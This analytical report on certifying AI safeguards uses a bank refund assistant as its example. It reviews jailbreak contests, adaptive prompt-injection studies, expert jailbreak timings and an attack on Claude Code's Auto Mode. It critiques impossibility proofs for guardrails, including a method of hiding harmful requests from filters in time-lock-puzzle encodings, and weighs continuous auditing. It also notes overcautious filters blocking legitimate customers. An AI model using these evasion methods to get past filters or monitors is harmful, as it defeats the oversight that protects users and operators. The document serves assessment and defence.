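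The study's results are also a reason not to leave that search entirely to software. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. Automated attackers have probably improved since 2025.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. An attacker with less time and computing power might fail where they succeeded, and they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Another study, cited in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), had a similar result, bypassing all eight defences it tested. These experiments cover only the defences tested so far, whereas NIST's proof is about fixed sets of safeguards in general.

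Commercial products can have the same problem. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test Anthropic commissioned for Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. In August 2026, within about two weeks of Auto Mode becoming the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked it and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

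If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the clean test gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the attack success rate. Chance can hardly explain the gap, even with a small sample. The bound covers only attacks like those in the 72 scenarios, and Rehberger chose his own attack.

Airline and retail service agents are closer to the bank's assistant. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) found that attacks designed around a company's own policies worked much better on these agents than standard tricks. Under attack, the agents often failed to follow even the simple rule to authenticate a customer before taking a sensitive action. A bank whose red team tries only standard tricks will therefore get a result that makes its assistant look safer than it is.

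### Competitions with thousands of attackers

Public competitions give a better idea of what a large and varied crowd can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one where almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

The organisers then tried a selection of the attacks again. With a single query, they produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries, close to 100% for most models. Because the attacks were a selection, these rates are a poor guide to a beginner's chances and are more relevant to a thief who can copy what others have discovered. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the competition, so a bank can't assume that a new model from its vendor is safe from old attacks.

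Gray Swan, a company that runs such competitions, publishes the newest figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests. In its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers broke all 24 ranked models within those 12 days. By the repeated-attempts formula, an attacker would need about 1,000 independent tries for a 95% chance of breaking the most resistant model, and about 25 for the least resistant.

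The tracker also lists totals, apparently for the same contest, of 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks (2.8% of attempts). Only 1,179 participants broke anything, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. So most people who try to cheat an assistant may well fail, while a few skilled ones succeed repeatedly.

The 3.4% and 2.8% figures come from different models and tasks, and Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt, so the fall from one to the other isn't a reliable measure of progress. The 38-fold difference between the best and worst models in a single contest is more informative.

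Competition conditions also differ from those at a bank, because participants can win prizes and aren't reported to the police. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a two-week contest with 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't pick a target by reputation, and turned off step-by-step reasoning in ten of the models to make the comparison fairer. A customer who leaves reasoning on in one of those ten is using a configuration that the contest didn't test.

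### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed how long its experts take to get past models' safeguards. In its early tests, published in May 2024, this took hardly any time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, four models gave harmful responses in 90 to 100% of cases when researchers repeated basic attacks five times.

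By December 2025 some models were much harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. On each, an expert looked for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological weapons. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The expert used a publicly known weakness to break the first but had to develop a new attack for the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

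Seven hours is still less than a working day, and AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The comparison also covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different providers, and about 10 minutes for requests that developers have defended less. Developers probably pay less attention to refund fraud at a bank than to biological weapons, so the bank should not count on seven hours.

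The bank also cannot rely on buying a more capable model. In AISI's data, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The effort developers put into safeguards seemed to matter more.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later paper from FAR.AI, estimated how much money, rather than time, an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under 300 dollars, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. This contradicts the idea that every safeguard can be broken quickly and cheaply, though it doesn't show that the last two models are unbreakable. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards wouldn't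 have to wait for new ones to be invented.

### From disclosure to exploitation

The bank's refund counter runs on ordinary software, and someone who breaks into the server could change the limit.

When researchers disclose a software flaw, attackers can learn about it at the same time as the people who have to install the fix. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) uses data from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, on 3,549 flaws and the first known exploit for each. The median delay between disclosure and first exploit fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to 68 days in 2021, 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

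These figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, which are less than 1% of all known flaws, down from about 1.5%. The median is exactly zero partly because times are rounded to whole days. Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis with the EU's vulnerability database and found that the figure fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to five for those published in 2023. But 99.8% of those records are also in the US catalogue, so this tests a different way of dating exploits and isn't independent confirmation.

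Most of this fall happened before AI agents could do such work, so AI did not cause it. AI has most clearly changed the step from knowing about a flaw to using it. In a 2024 study that Mayoral-Vilches cites, an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their descriptions, and 7% without them. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI similarly found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, showed a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

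AI agents have also become better at long attacks. AISI tests this in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to get through a series of stages. In its December 2025 report, models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages of one range, but seldom completed the other two. A year later, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built. Success on a simulated network may not carry over to a real bank, but an assessor who judged the bank's server against the attackers of December 2025 would have assumed much weaker attackers than those available a year later.

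Defenders have the same tools as attackers. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 18 real, previously unknown flaws, at about $152 per task. A bank can pay for such a search as easily as a thief can, but it also needs staff to fix the flaws.

### The Cyber Resilience Act argument

Mayoral-Vilches uses these figures to criticize the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as internet-connected cameras and robots. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. These include ensuring that products reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and handling flaws that emerge during a support period.

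A product undergoes one conformity assessment when it enters the market, and another only after a substantial modification. Suppose a camera passes in January with a flaw that nobody knows about, and in February an AI agent finds the flaw for around 100 dollars. Attackers can now take over the camera, but nothing triggers a new assessment because the manufacturer hasn't changed it. Mayoral-Vilches argues that running the process more carefully can't solve this, because the attackers have changed, not the product.

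He accepts that the Act can cope with more flaws, since it lets manufacturers deal with the most serious ones first, but he thinks it fails on speed. He wants the law to set a regularly updated baseline of what attackers can do, to require reassessment when that baseline changes, and to make conformity depend on continuous defence by AI agents under human supervision.

His employer, Alias Robotics, sells such a defence, and the paper presents tests of that product as evidence for the remedy. With the product installed, an AI attacker's success rate fell from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. These are a vendor's results and need independent replication. The company's interest does not affect the legal argument, which anyone can check against the Act.

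Mayoral-Vilches identifies a real gap, the same one that a newly discovered attack exposes in the AI Act, but he overstates what follows from it. He calls the certified property "technically true and practically empty" in one place and calls the certificate false in another. The certificate isn't false, because a statement about the flaws known in January is still true in February. It may not be empty either, if the manufacturer had to remove a hundred known flaws to obtain it.

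The median of zero days is also a problem for some forms of continuous assessment. If attackers use a flaw before anyone has disclosed it, an hourly scan for known flaws will miss it just as an annual one would. His remedy includes searching for unknown flaws and detecting intruders, both of which could help. Limiting the damage an intruder can do would also help, and such a limit needs less frequent reassessment.

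### Where the charge is weaker

There is good evidence that safeguards can become much harder to break, at least for the best-defended models and subjects. It is less clear that individual repairs last. AISI's expert needed a new attack for the second model, which suggests that the known ones no longer worked. But the attacks from the 2025 competition also worked on models that were not included in it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and developers can't repair the copies that other people already have.

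A successful attack in a laboratory does not always lead to harm. More than 99% of known software flaws have no record of being exploited. AISI notes that its jailbreak measurements don't show whether the model's answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. At the bank, a thief who gets past the assistant's safeguards still needs an account to receive the money, and staff may notice the theft.

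Attackers don't always have the upper hand either. In a study that Mayoral-Vilches helped conduct and also cites, AI agents competed in 23 contests. Defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion. These results are less alarming than his argument about the Act.

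A safeguard that will eventually fail can still delay misuse. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when it becomes practical for malicious users. The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of its length. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A good safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay widespread access to its hacking skills by some months, which is shorter than the four-year term of an AI Act certificate.

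### What expires in days, in months and hardly at all

None of these studies followed a system from certification to its first break, so the periods below are estimates from related measurements.

| Claim | How long to rely on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Attackers can't break this safeguard" | Days, if it was ever true | All 24 ranked models broke in a 12-day contest |
| "This product has no known exploitable flaws" | Days | For half of exploited flaws, the exploit now appears by the day of disclosure |
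| "An expert needs seven hours to break this model" | Months | The time needed changed 40-fold between models released six months apart, and attackers share what they learn |
| "Only closed models offer this much help to hackers" | Months | Open-weight models trail by four to seven months |
| "The assistant can't pay more than 60 refunds a day" | Until someone changes the program or its settings, or breaks into the server | The limit doesn't depend on how an attack is worded |
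| "Version 13 passed these tests on this date" | Indefinitely | It is a record of a past event |

Some claims combine a record with a prediction. It will always be true that the bank's specialists spent 80 hours, but the next team could succeed the following day if someone publishes a trick against the vendor's model.

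## Whether any fixed set of safeguards can be certified as secure

All 24 models in the November contest were broken within 12 days, but a better safeguard might have withstood the attacks. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of safeguards can withstand every prompt, and cited it as support for replacing a "one and done" model of security with constant monitoring and updating. The proof shows less than NIST claimed, although the practical advice is mostly sound. If it did show what NIST claimed, no assessor could truthfully certify a fixed set of safeguards as secure.

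Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the argument in May as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy (Vassilev, 2026). According to NIST, the proof implies that every AI system has some prompt that will make it break its rules, and an attacker only has to find it. The trade press repeated this strong version of the claim, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

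### Policies, prompts and checkers

The definitions and proofs below come from a preprint with the same title, Vassilev (2025). A policy, Π, is an organisation's decision about which prompts to accept. Ω is the set of all possible prompts, and Γ is the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". In an ideal system with no limit on prompt length, Ω is infinite. Γ is also infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words, such as a question about the weather and an instruction to ignore the question.

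A checker, *C*, is a program that takes a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*. It returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* proves it. Vassilev uses checkers to represent every kind of safeguard. At the bank, *T* might be "this message is a forbidden attempt to get a refund".

Theorem 2 states that for any checker there is a true statement *T* such that *C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every proof *p*. There is therefore always some truth related to the forbidden prompts that the checker can never confirm. Theorem 3 states the same for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length.

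### How the proof works

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. Gregory Chaitin recast the result in 1974 in terms of the length of computer programs. A very short program can print the word "refund" a million times, but a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the letters themselves. Vassilev applies Chaitin's argument to forbidden prompts:

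1. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only a finite number of programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a search program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*. The program then outputs that *x* and stops.
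4. The search program contains the number *n* once, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of it has a fixed length. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and *n* is one million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would have output *x* despite being far shorter than *n*. The statement about *x* would then be false, but the checker accepts only true statements. So the program never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any forbidden prompt.

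The version for real systems has a gap. When prompts have a maximum length, *n* can't grow forever, because a program can output any prompt by containing it. Vassilev therefore considers two cases. If programs of up to *n* bits can't output some forbidden prompts, the argument works as before. If they can output all of them, the statement is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case too, since the checker accepts no proof, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

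This case could easily arise. At Vassilev's estimate of four characters per token, the unit in which models read text, a prompt of a million tokens has about 32 million bits. The search program has to contain the checker, so if the checker is a language model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the program has about 16 billion bits, unless someone can compress it drastically. The contradiction requires *n* to be at least that large, which is 500 times the length of the longest prompt, and at that size the statement is false for every prompt.

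### A filter can block what it can't describe

Even the ideal version doesn't show that a forbidden prompt gets through. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs that output *x*, whereas a safeguard has to establish that *x* is forbidden in order to block it. Vassilev mentions "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" as a possible *T*, but the proof doesn't show that such a statement is unprovable. The bank's filter can stop a message without any information about the programs that could have produced it.

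Suppose the bank bans every message containing the word "refund". Theorem 2 applies because there are infinitely many such messages, but a one-line filter catches them all.

Another problem is that the search in the proof requires a perfect filter. As written, the search goes through every forbidden prompt up to a given length before moving on to longer ones, so it needs a program that determines which prompts are forbidden. The proof could avoid this problem by searching all prompts, since Chaitin's result holds for any text. But then the policy would have no role in the proof, and the same unprovable statement would be true of countless harmless messages.

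A filter that refuses everything is the simplest counterexample to the strong claim, because no prompt can get past its one rule. But the filter is useless, because the 50 or so customers a day who are owed a refund would get nothing from the assistant.

### What the broad conclusion still needs

The argument rules out every useful safeguard only if we also assume that a useful system must answer legitimate prompts and that no finite set of rules can separate all of these from the forbidden ones. The theorem includes neither assumption. Vassilev argues for the second separately, on the grounds that language is ambiguous. For example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem or a role-play, spread it over several polite messages, or draw the crucial word with punctuation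 marks. If a system reads outside documents, attackers can plant confusing text in them.

These are good reasons to expect filters to fail, and the contests and experiments show that they do, but this doesn't prove that every filter must fail. One rule can cover infinitely many phrasings, as the ban on "refund" does, and a filter can refuse anything ambiguous, though that would block the historian as well as the thief.

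Nobody appears to have published a direct objection to Vassilev's proof. The closest work is *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), which doesn't discuss Vassilev's NIST paper but supplies much of what it lacks. It deals with a model's outputs rather than its prompts. A guard is "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both. For example, a guard that blocks every output is sound but not permissive.

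Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine, for every output, whether the policy forbids it. An exact guard requires a decidable policy because the guard would itself be such an algorithm. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable because the guard would have to predict what any program will eventually do, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. Under an undecidable policy, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

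Their theorem has limits, which they state. If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so an exact guard exists in principle, though no general method can construct it from the length limit. A guard that makes infinitely many errors may also make them very rarely in practice. For any fixed pattern of ordinary use, a sound guard can block permitted outputs arbitrarily rarely by passing only a finite list of approved outputs. The bank could do something similar by limiting the assistant to 500 replies approved by staff. No attacker could get it to write anything else, but a customer with an unusual complaint would have to phone the bank instead.

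### Other impossibility results

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a prompt filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability, so a filter that refuses everything doesn't count. The filter must also run much faster than the model it protects, and it can't look inside the model. These assumptions are realistic for a lightweight filter placed in front of a vendor's compute-intensive model.

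An attacker can encrypt a harmful request and hide it in the apparently random word choices of an innocent message. The encryption key is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set amount of time even on many computers at once. The attacker makes the puzzle from two secret prime numbers, which provide a shortcut to the answer. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the message from a harmless one. The result depends on the assumption that such puzzles exist, which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved.

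The result also depends on an unusual model. Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no such filter can protect. The one they construct looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They admit that it is contrived, but point out that in 2016 thieves stole over 60 million dollars from the Ethereum network through a weakness that had once seemed equally artificial. A further result is that an output filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, where harm is itself hard to recognise. This gives the bank a reason not to trust an outside filter to control a model it has reason to distrust, but it isn't evidence that every filtered model can be broken.

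A third approach uses geometry. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. They show that such a defence can't have all three of these properties:

- it leaves safe prompts unchanged
- it makes every prompt safe
- it is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites

Suppose prompts have a risk score and only those below 50 are safe. The defence has to leave prompts with scores of 49, 49.9 and 49.99 unchanged. If the defence is continuous, it must also leave unchanged some prompt that scores exactly 50, which isn't safe. Under stronger conditions on how steeply the risk rises, a whole region of prompts stays above 50 even after the defence is applied.

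A computer has checked these proofs, but they assume that prompts form a space without gaps, whereas text comes in separate characters. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues show only that a defence must merge some different prompts to make them all safe. This would hardly matter to the bank if the merged prompts were both attempts at theft and got the same refusal. The main theorem also doesn't cover fixed blocklists, filters on outputs, human review or systems that reject a prompt outright, and most banks would use at least one of these.

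*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) comes closest to the problem of point-in-time certificates. It considers very general systems that can rewrite their own code without limit. No algorithm can determine, for all such systems, whether a certified safety property will survive the next rewrite. A single fixed system may be verifiable at one moment, but its certificate doesn't automatically apply to later versions.

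This doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular update is safe. As Amer and colleagues note, people have formally verified an operating-system kernel even though no algorithm can verify every program. The bank's assistant also doesn't rewrite itself. The vendor or the bank changes it, and the bank can test each new version before customers use it.

### Making attacks too expensive

Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating safeguards against what the teams find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

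The theorem is no special reason to update safeguards, because an updated set is still finite, and if the theorem applies to the old set, it applies to the new one as well. The better argument for updating is practical: a prompt that worked against the old safeguards may fail against the new ones, and the proof doesn't show attackers how to find another. It doesn't show defenders how to design an update either, so they still depend on what the red team discovers.

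NIST's announcement describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This is more realistic than perfect security, and the bank can do the calculation. Suppose a new exploit costs 100,000 euros to find, and the limit of 60 refunds a day means that a thief can take at most 12,000 euros before staff step in, so the search isn't worth the money. But if 20 banks use the same vendor's model and have the same limit, one exploit could bring in 240,000 euros. Vassilev warns that attackers soon reuse a weakness from one company's system in another's, so the bank can't work out an attacker's profit from its own losses alone.

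An attacker who wants to embarrass the bank, or who works for a government, may not care about profit. Deterring them requires making the attack cost more than they can spend, which is much harder than making it unprofitable. The cost also falls as AI gets better at finding attacks. Limiting the damage is therefore the safest of the three recommendations, because it helps even when the attacker finds a working attack first.

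### What a certificate could still claim

If Vassilev is right about the practical situation, an assessor should never certify that an assistant "can't be jailbroken", but can still make more modest claims. Amer and colleagues recommend that an assurance identify the policy, the outputs or actions it covers and the assumptions behind it, and that it distinguish proved guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectations. They also recommend describing what the safeguards wrongly block, since a refusal can do harm too, for example when an overcautious filter stops a customer from reporting a stolen card.

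For the bank, a truthful certificate might contain these statements:

- *Guaranteed:* the refund program stops automatic payments after 60 a day, whatever the assistant writes, provided that every payment goes through the program and nobody alters it.
- *Measured:* a red team with a stated budget, skill and level of access found no way to obtain a refund from version 13 by a stated date.
- *Measured:* version 13 refused a stated share of honest refund requests in a sample of ordinary conversations.
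- *Not claimed:* that the assistant will resist other attackers, larger budgets or later methods.

The guarantee is possible because it concerns an action. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions if and only if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. But this doesn't ensure that the 60 permitted refunds are legitimate. To stop all wrongful refunds, the program would have to determine who is owed money, and the bank's records may not contain enough information to do that.

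The two measured statements apply only to version 13. If the bank follows Vassilev's advice and updates the safeguards every week, an assessor will have to either repeat the measurements every week or certify the way the bank makes and tests its updates.

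## Monitoring conformity continuously after release

An assessor can't visit the bank after every weekly update, but software can repeat some of the assessor's measurements. In January 2026 ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations, published a procedure for this, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008). It describes how an organisation turns requirements into measurements, repeats them automatically and uses the results to update a system's conformity status.

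ETSI wrote it largely with the AI Act in mind, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release but doesn't specify how often. ETSI acknowledges that the Act doesn't mandate this method, but expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment. Until one does, following the method gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

### From a requirement to a threshold

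In the first phase, scoping, the organisation decides what to monitor. It collects the requirements that apply to the system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If requirements conflict, binding law takes precedence over harmonised standards, which take precedence over industry practice and internal rules.

In the second phase, which ETSI calls operationalisation, the organisation makes these requirements measurable. It names the qualities that matter, lists the risks to each, writes requirements with metrics, and chooses how to measure each one. The bank's risk register already contains most of this for misstated fees, including the threshold of four errors in a weekly sample of 400 answers. The bank would add the quality at stake (accuracy) and a way to measure it, such as a program that compares each answer with the price list.

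The bank also records how often it measures, why it chose the threshold, how long it keeps the evidence and how uncertain the result is. All this goes into one file that people can read and that also configures the monitoring software. The file can include a query to a vendor's own assessment results, so the bank could automatically check the status of the vendor's model if the vendor publishes those results.

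The organisation under assessment makes most of these choices, including the thresholds. It can also narrow the assessment by accepting a risk, because ETSI leaves out accepted risks. If the bank accepted the risk that customers writing in a second language get worse help, the monitor would not report on it, however bad the help became.

### The loop and its three modes

Once the file is ready, the assessment runs as a loop:

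1. Software gathers evidence, such as logs, samples of output and incident reports, and calculates the metrics.
2. It compares each result with its threshold and records any breach as a finding.
3. It produces a report and updates the system's status to compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
4. The organisation corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

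A schedule, a system update, or an event such as a sudden change in the data or a security anomaly can start a new round of assessment. Deploying a new model always starts one. People decide what counts as a finding during a traditional audit, whereas ETSI's method puts most of that judgement into the file for the software to apply.

The method has three modes. In self-assessment, the provider reviews the reports and records the status itself. In third-party assessment, an outside body receives the reports and evidence and reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits reports from either of the other two modes before issuing a certificate. If the body's software processes new evidence as it arrives, it can automatically renew or revoke the certificate, which ETSI calls a "living certificate".

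A living certificate would partly solve the problem of outdated assessments. A buyer could check whether the system met its thresholds this week, instead of relying on an assessment from three years ago. But the provider still runs the measurements and supplies the evidence. ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of that evidence and the certification body liable for applying the decision rules correctly. It is unclear who is responsible when both do their jobs properly but the metric measures the wrong thing.

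### A leak rate that passes

ETSI works through two examples in an annex. The companies are invented, so the examples illustrate how the method works but not how well.

| | Support assistant | Sales forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Personal data ends up in summaries or logs | Shoppers change their habits, and the forecasts go wrong |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data | Population Stability Index |
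| Frequency | Weekly, and at every deployment | Daily, and at every deployment |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% | At most 0.20 |
| Result | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| Status | Conformant | Non-conformant (temporary) |

The first system summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies for staff. One program scans the system's logs and a sample of its outputs for names, and another scans them for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses. Together they find personal data in 0.3% of the items, so the system passes.

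At 100,000 outputs, a rate of 0.3% means 300 leaks, and the threshold would allow 500, even though the written requirement is that answers and logs contain no readable personal data. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. For instance, a scanner might mistake a product name for a surname.

The 300 are therefore suspected leaks, and estimating the true number requires knowing the scanner's error rates. If the scanner catches 80% of real leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean outputs, then about 200 of the 300 are real, 100 are false alarms, and the scanner has missed another 50 leaks. If it instead catches only 30% of real leaks and never raises a false alarm, there are 1,000 leaks, twice as many as the threshold allows, but the report still shows a rate of 0.3% and a pass.

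ETSI's sample report gives the status as "conformant" and cites the EU's data protection regulation among its references. But the company's engineers set the threshold, documenting a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. A data protection authority or a customer whose phone number was in one of the summaries would not have to agree with them.

### A drift index that fails

The second system predicts an online shop's sales for the coming week. Its developers trained it on past sales, so its forecasts may become unreliable if shoppers start to behave differently. The Population Stability Index (PSI) measures how far the current data have moved from the training data. It divides the data into groups and compares each group's expected share, *eᵢ*, with its actual share, *aᵢ*:

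PSI = Σ(*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

If every share is unchanged, the index is zero. It is never negative, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign for every group.

Suppose that when the bank tested its assistant, 50% of users were under 40, 30% were 40 to 64, and 20% were 65 or older. Then the bank buys a smaller bank with older customers, and the shares become 30%, 30% and 40%.

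| Age group | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 × ln(0.30/0.50) = 0.102 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 65 or older | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 × ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.241 |

An index of about 0.24 would fail ETSI's threshold of 0.20. The bank could classify the change as small or significant, depending on which rule of thumb it uses. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier author's rule that values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a small change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality metrics for medical AI, classifies anything above 0.2 as significant.

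Banks have long used the index for credit scoring because defaults take time to appear. A bank that lends to 100 people and expects five to default within a year must wait a year to check that estimate. With the index, it can see within a month whether its applicants still resemble those in the model's training data.

But du Pisanie and colleagues also list several weaknesses. Neither rule of thumb accounts for the sample size or the number of groups, although both affect the index. If nothing has changed, random variation alone gives an average index of about (*k* − 1)/*m*, where *k* is the number of groups and *m* is the size of the new sample. With 20 groups and 100 conversations, that is 0.19, almost enough to trigger an alarm. With 100,000 conversations, it is 0.0002. If the new sample includes a group that was absent from the original data, such as the bank's first business customers,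 the index becomes infinite.

The index also doesn't identify the cause of a change or show whether the change does harm. The assistant may serve older customers just as well as younger ones. Two changes can offset each other in a model's average prediction, so a stable average doesn't prove that the customers are the same. For people who don't work with statistics, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions. In the bank's case, the overlap is 30% + 30% + 20%, or 80%.

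In ETSI's example, the index had been above the threshold for three consecutive days by 7 August. The company planned to retrain the model and adjust how it processes its inputs by 15 August. This shows the benefit of continuous monitoring, since an annual audit could have missed the change for months. However, the plan doesn't cover what the shop should do with its forecasts during the eight days before the deadline. The shop could order stock by hand or keep a larger reserve.

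### A regulator's criticism and an auditor's reply

Regulators have also criticised traditional audits of AI. On 30 April 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) published a letter to all the banks, insurers and pension fund trustees it supervises, based on a review of selected large firms in late 2025. APRA found that firms relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which it calls "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few had continuous monitoring that would promptly detect drift, bias or failed controls.

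APRA now expects firms to monitor AI continuously, in proportion to how critical each use is. It still expects a comprehensive assessment before deployment, and it may take enforcement action against firms that manage their AI risks badly. Progress since then seems to have been slow. In November, APRA's John Lonsdale said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*).

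The letter doesn't give the number of firms in the review or show that those with continuous monitoring had fewer failures, so it is a supervisor's judgement rather than a measurement. The criticism of point-in-time methods is more convincing than the criticism of samples. A fresh random sample of 400 answers every week is a reasonable way to estimate how often the assistant misstates fees, and ETSI's own leak scanner works partly from sampled outputs. Samples are much less useful when they are old, or when failures are very rare or caused by an attacker.

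Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, disputes that continuous monitoring can replace audits in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (2026). Brown agrees that a system audited in March may be very different by September. But a monitor is itself software, sometimes another AI system, and somebody has to establish that it measures the right things and that its thresholds make sense. If a second monitor does this, that monitor needs checking too. Brown calls this the "bootstrapping problem" and argues that the chain of checks has to end with a qualified, independent person who examines the evidence on a particular day.

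Brown's main evidence is clause 5.1 of ETSI's specification, under which stakeholders review and approve the file of metrics and thresholds once before the loop begins, and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or its requirements. This approval is a point-in-time assessment of the monitoring, not of the AI system. He therefore recommends three layers: the AI system, continuous monitoring of the system, and a periodic independent review of the monitoring.

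Brown's firm sells such reviews, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check his argument against ETSI's text. He is right that the method depends on an initial approval, but it is less clear whether that approval has to be independent. ETSI defines a stakeholder as anyone with an interest in the system, which could include the bank's own managers. In the third-party mode, an outside assessor has to verify or accept the metrics, but in self-assessment the provider is its own auditor. ETSI calls independence a fundamental requirement in all modes, yet a bank could assess itself without any outsider reviewing its thresholds. Brown's independent review would be a useful addition to self-assessment, where ETSI doesn't clearly require an outside review.

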